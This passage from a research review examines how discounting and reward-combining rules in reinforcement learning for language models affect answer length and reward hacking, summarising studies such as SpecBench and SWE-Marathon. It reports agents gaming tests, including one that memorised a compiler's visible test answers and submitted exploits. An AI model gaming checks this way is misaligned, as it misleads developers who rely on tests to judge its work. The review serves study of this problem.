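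The experiment nearly isolates the effect of the combining rule on reward hacking, since the training data and the process reward model stayed the same. But the sum can take much larger values than the minimum, which may by itself destabilise training. The experiment didn't compare discounted and undiscounted sums.

Han and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They had a second language model locate the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that the tokens before it could receive more credit than the tokens after it. Giving the earlier tokens the same credit as a right answer, instead of no positive credit, raised the average length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered average accuracy from 65.7 to 64.0 per cent, probably because the model could get more credit by padding the correct part before it reached a difficult step. Training with full credit was still more accurate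 than ordinary GRPO, which scored 61.7 per cent with answers of 1,279 tokens.

### Discounting to shorten answers

Long answers are slow and expensive to generate. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) shorten them by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ for each reasoning token. A correct answer with K reasoning tokens earns γᴷ, and a wrong answer still earns 0.

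They justify this with Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal at every γ close enough to 1. Let p be the probability of a right answer and L the average length of the right answers, counting the step that ends the answer. When γ is close to 1, the expected score is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes, so any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs it. If two policies are equally accurate, the one with shorter correct answers scores higher. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

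The hierarchy ranks policies by gain, then by bias, then by further tie-breaks. All policies here have a gain of 0 because every answer ends. Their bias is their accuracy, so the hierarchy ranks them by accuracy first and then by the length of their right answers.

The discount factor γ has to be very close to 1 for a small gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra tokens it requires. Suppose one policy is right 90 per cent of the time with 1,000 reasoning tokens, and another is right 89 per cent of the time with 500. The more accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.99998, an effective horizon of roughly 45,000 tokens. If the second policy were right 89.9 per cent of the time, the horizon would have to exceed about 450,000 tokens.

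The result also depends on treating each question as a separate episode. If the model instead answered an endless series of questions and maximised its long-run average reward per token, being right 60 per cent of the time in 300 tokens (0.002 per token) would be better than being right 90 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens (0.0009 per token).

#### Results on maths tests

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. The table shows the results for three of them.

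| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
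| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. The fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave answers 14 to 22 per cent shorter, with a similar pattern in accuracy. The large gains on AMC and AIME are weaker evidence than they look, because these competitions have few questions. AIME has 30 questions, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers.

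The researchers chose the discount factor by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the shortest answers without reducing accuracy on the training questions. Their theory explains why such a value can exist, but they didn't use it to calculate the value. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened the answers further and could reduce accuracy.

A discount can easily reward a model for leaving out necessary parts of its response. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues also penalised large changes to the model during training, because it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

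A small penalty for every token usually has a similar effect to discounting, but the two can differ on questions the model rarely solves. Suppose an attempt takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, trying has an expected score of −0.09, so giving up immediately is better. With γ = 0.9999 and no penalty, trying has an expected score of about 0.009 and giving up scores 0, so trying is better.

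#### Shortcuts and the length tax

If the checker can be fooled, discounting favours whichever route to the reward is shorter. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a task with an honest solution of about eight tool calls and a shortcut of two. If both are certain to earn a final reward of 1, an agent that doesn't discount is indifferent between them. With γ = 0.95 per call, the honest solution is worth 0.70 and the shortcut 0.95. Discounting would favour the honest solution if the exploit took longer.

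The preference for shorter routes can be strong even with a mild discount. *ProCredit* (2026) calls it a "length tax", because every extra turn delays all the rewards that follow. The paper groups successful attempts at the same task and calculates the average credit per turn for each attempt. In three sets of results, the shortest attempt had the highest average in 92 to 94 per cent of groups at γ = 0.95. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1 reduced this to between 5 and 16 per cent.

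### Reward hacking on long tasks

Developers now give coding agents tasks that take hours, and often rely on automated tests because the agents write more code than anyone can review. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such tests reflect the quality of the program. Agents were given 30 tasks, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. They could see and run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

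The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks had larger gaps than some long ones.

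Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits, which are reward hacking in the usual sense, were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, as an honest but limited programmer might. In one of the rare exploits, an agent memorised the answers to a compiler's visible tests and passed 97 per cent of them but none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent selected the memorised version because it had the higher visible score.

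This also affects how to read their finding that less capable models have larger gaps. Pan and colleagues found the opposite when they strengthened agents trained on faulty proxies. A weaker model may have a larger gap because it can't build the whole system, even if it doesn't try to cheat.

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for exploits more directly. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 tasks, for 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens each. Every combination solved fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. The researchers used a language model to help search the records for signs of cheating. In 13.8 per cent of runs the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2 per cent it submitted work that contained one. None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. These rates are lower bounds, because the search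 would have missed any exploit that left no trace in the records.

The checks probably explain much of the difference from SpecBench. Desai and colleagues looked for loopholes before accepting a task, had another agent try to cheat, restricted access to outside help and used several kinds of hidden test. If developers trained a model with checks this strong, its failed exploits would earn no reward, so training would not reinforce them.

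### Why these results don't isolate the criterion

Both studies varied the tasks and trained no models, so the agents' behavior reflected whatever training their developers had given them. A longer task gives an agent more steps in which to exploit something, but it also differs from a short task in other ways that affect reward hacking.

An agent that can't complete a task honestly has more reason to look for a shortcut. Thaman tested 13 models on chains of up to seven linked tasks and found that exploits generally became more common, though unevenly, as the chains grew longer. In five-task chains, the average exploit rate was 8.1 per cent for the main tasks and 2.3 per cent for simpler ones. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

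The parts of a larger program can interact in many more ways, so a similar number of visible tests covers a smaller share of those interactions. In SpecBench, the shortest tasks had an average of 53 visible tests and the longest had 54, although the longest programs were about nine times the size. Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

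An agent can exploit a misspecified reward only if its environment gives it the opportunity. Thaman reduced exploit rates by 88 per cent by making the environment harder to manipulate, without lowering the success rate. The software that runs the model also affects how often it exploits the reward. Of the failed GPT-5.5 runs on SWE-Marathon that Desai and colleagues classified, 24 per cent involved reward hacking with one agent program and 57 per cent with another. The model was the same, so a difference in training criterion can't explain the gap.

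Later training seems to affect how often models use exploits. Thaman compared two models built on the same pretrained base and found exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs for DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, and in 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Because their later training differed in many respects, the comparison can't separate the effect of the optimality criterion from the effect of using reinforcement learning at all.

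#### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Researchers could run a clean experiment by training several copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same flawed tests, and varying only how they add up reward, for example by setting γ to 0.9, 0.99 or 1 per turn. They would have to keep the definition of a step and the treatment of answer length fixed, since GRPO's division by length can itself change behaviour. They would then score every copy on the same hidden tests without discounting. MONA's two language-model tasks come close to this design, but their longest horizon was two steps.

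Discounting also makes the rewards smaller and the answers shorter, so the copies could learn at different speeds. Researchers could rescale the rewards and, as Ayoub and colleagues did, have the discounted model write more answers so that each copy trains on a similar number of tokens. It would also help to compare copies that are equally good at the intended task, because a weak agent may also be unable to exploit the reward.

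The tasks should contain three kinds of flaw: a quick shortcut, an exploit that needs many turns of preparation, and a false reward that the agent can collect on every turn. Discounting should make the shortcut more attractive and the other two less attractive, so a test with only one kind could make either a long or a short horizon look safer, depending on the flaw. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls reward hacking in multi-turn training a natural next topic for research, and suggests it may become more pronounced when a model can reach an exploit through a series of actions.
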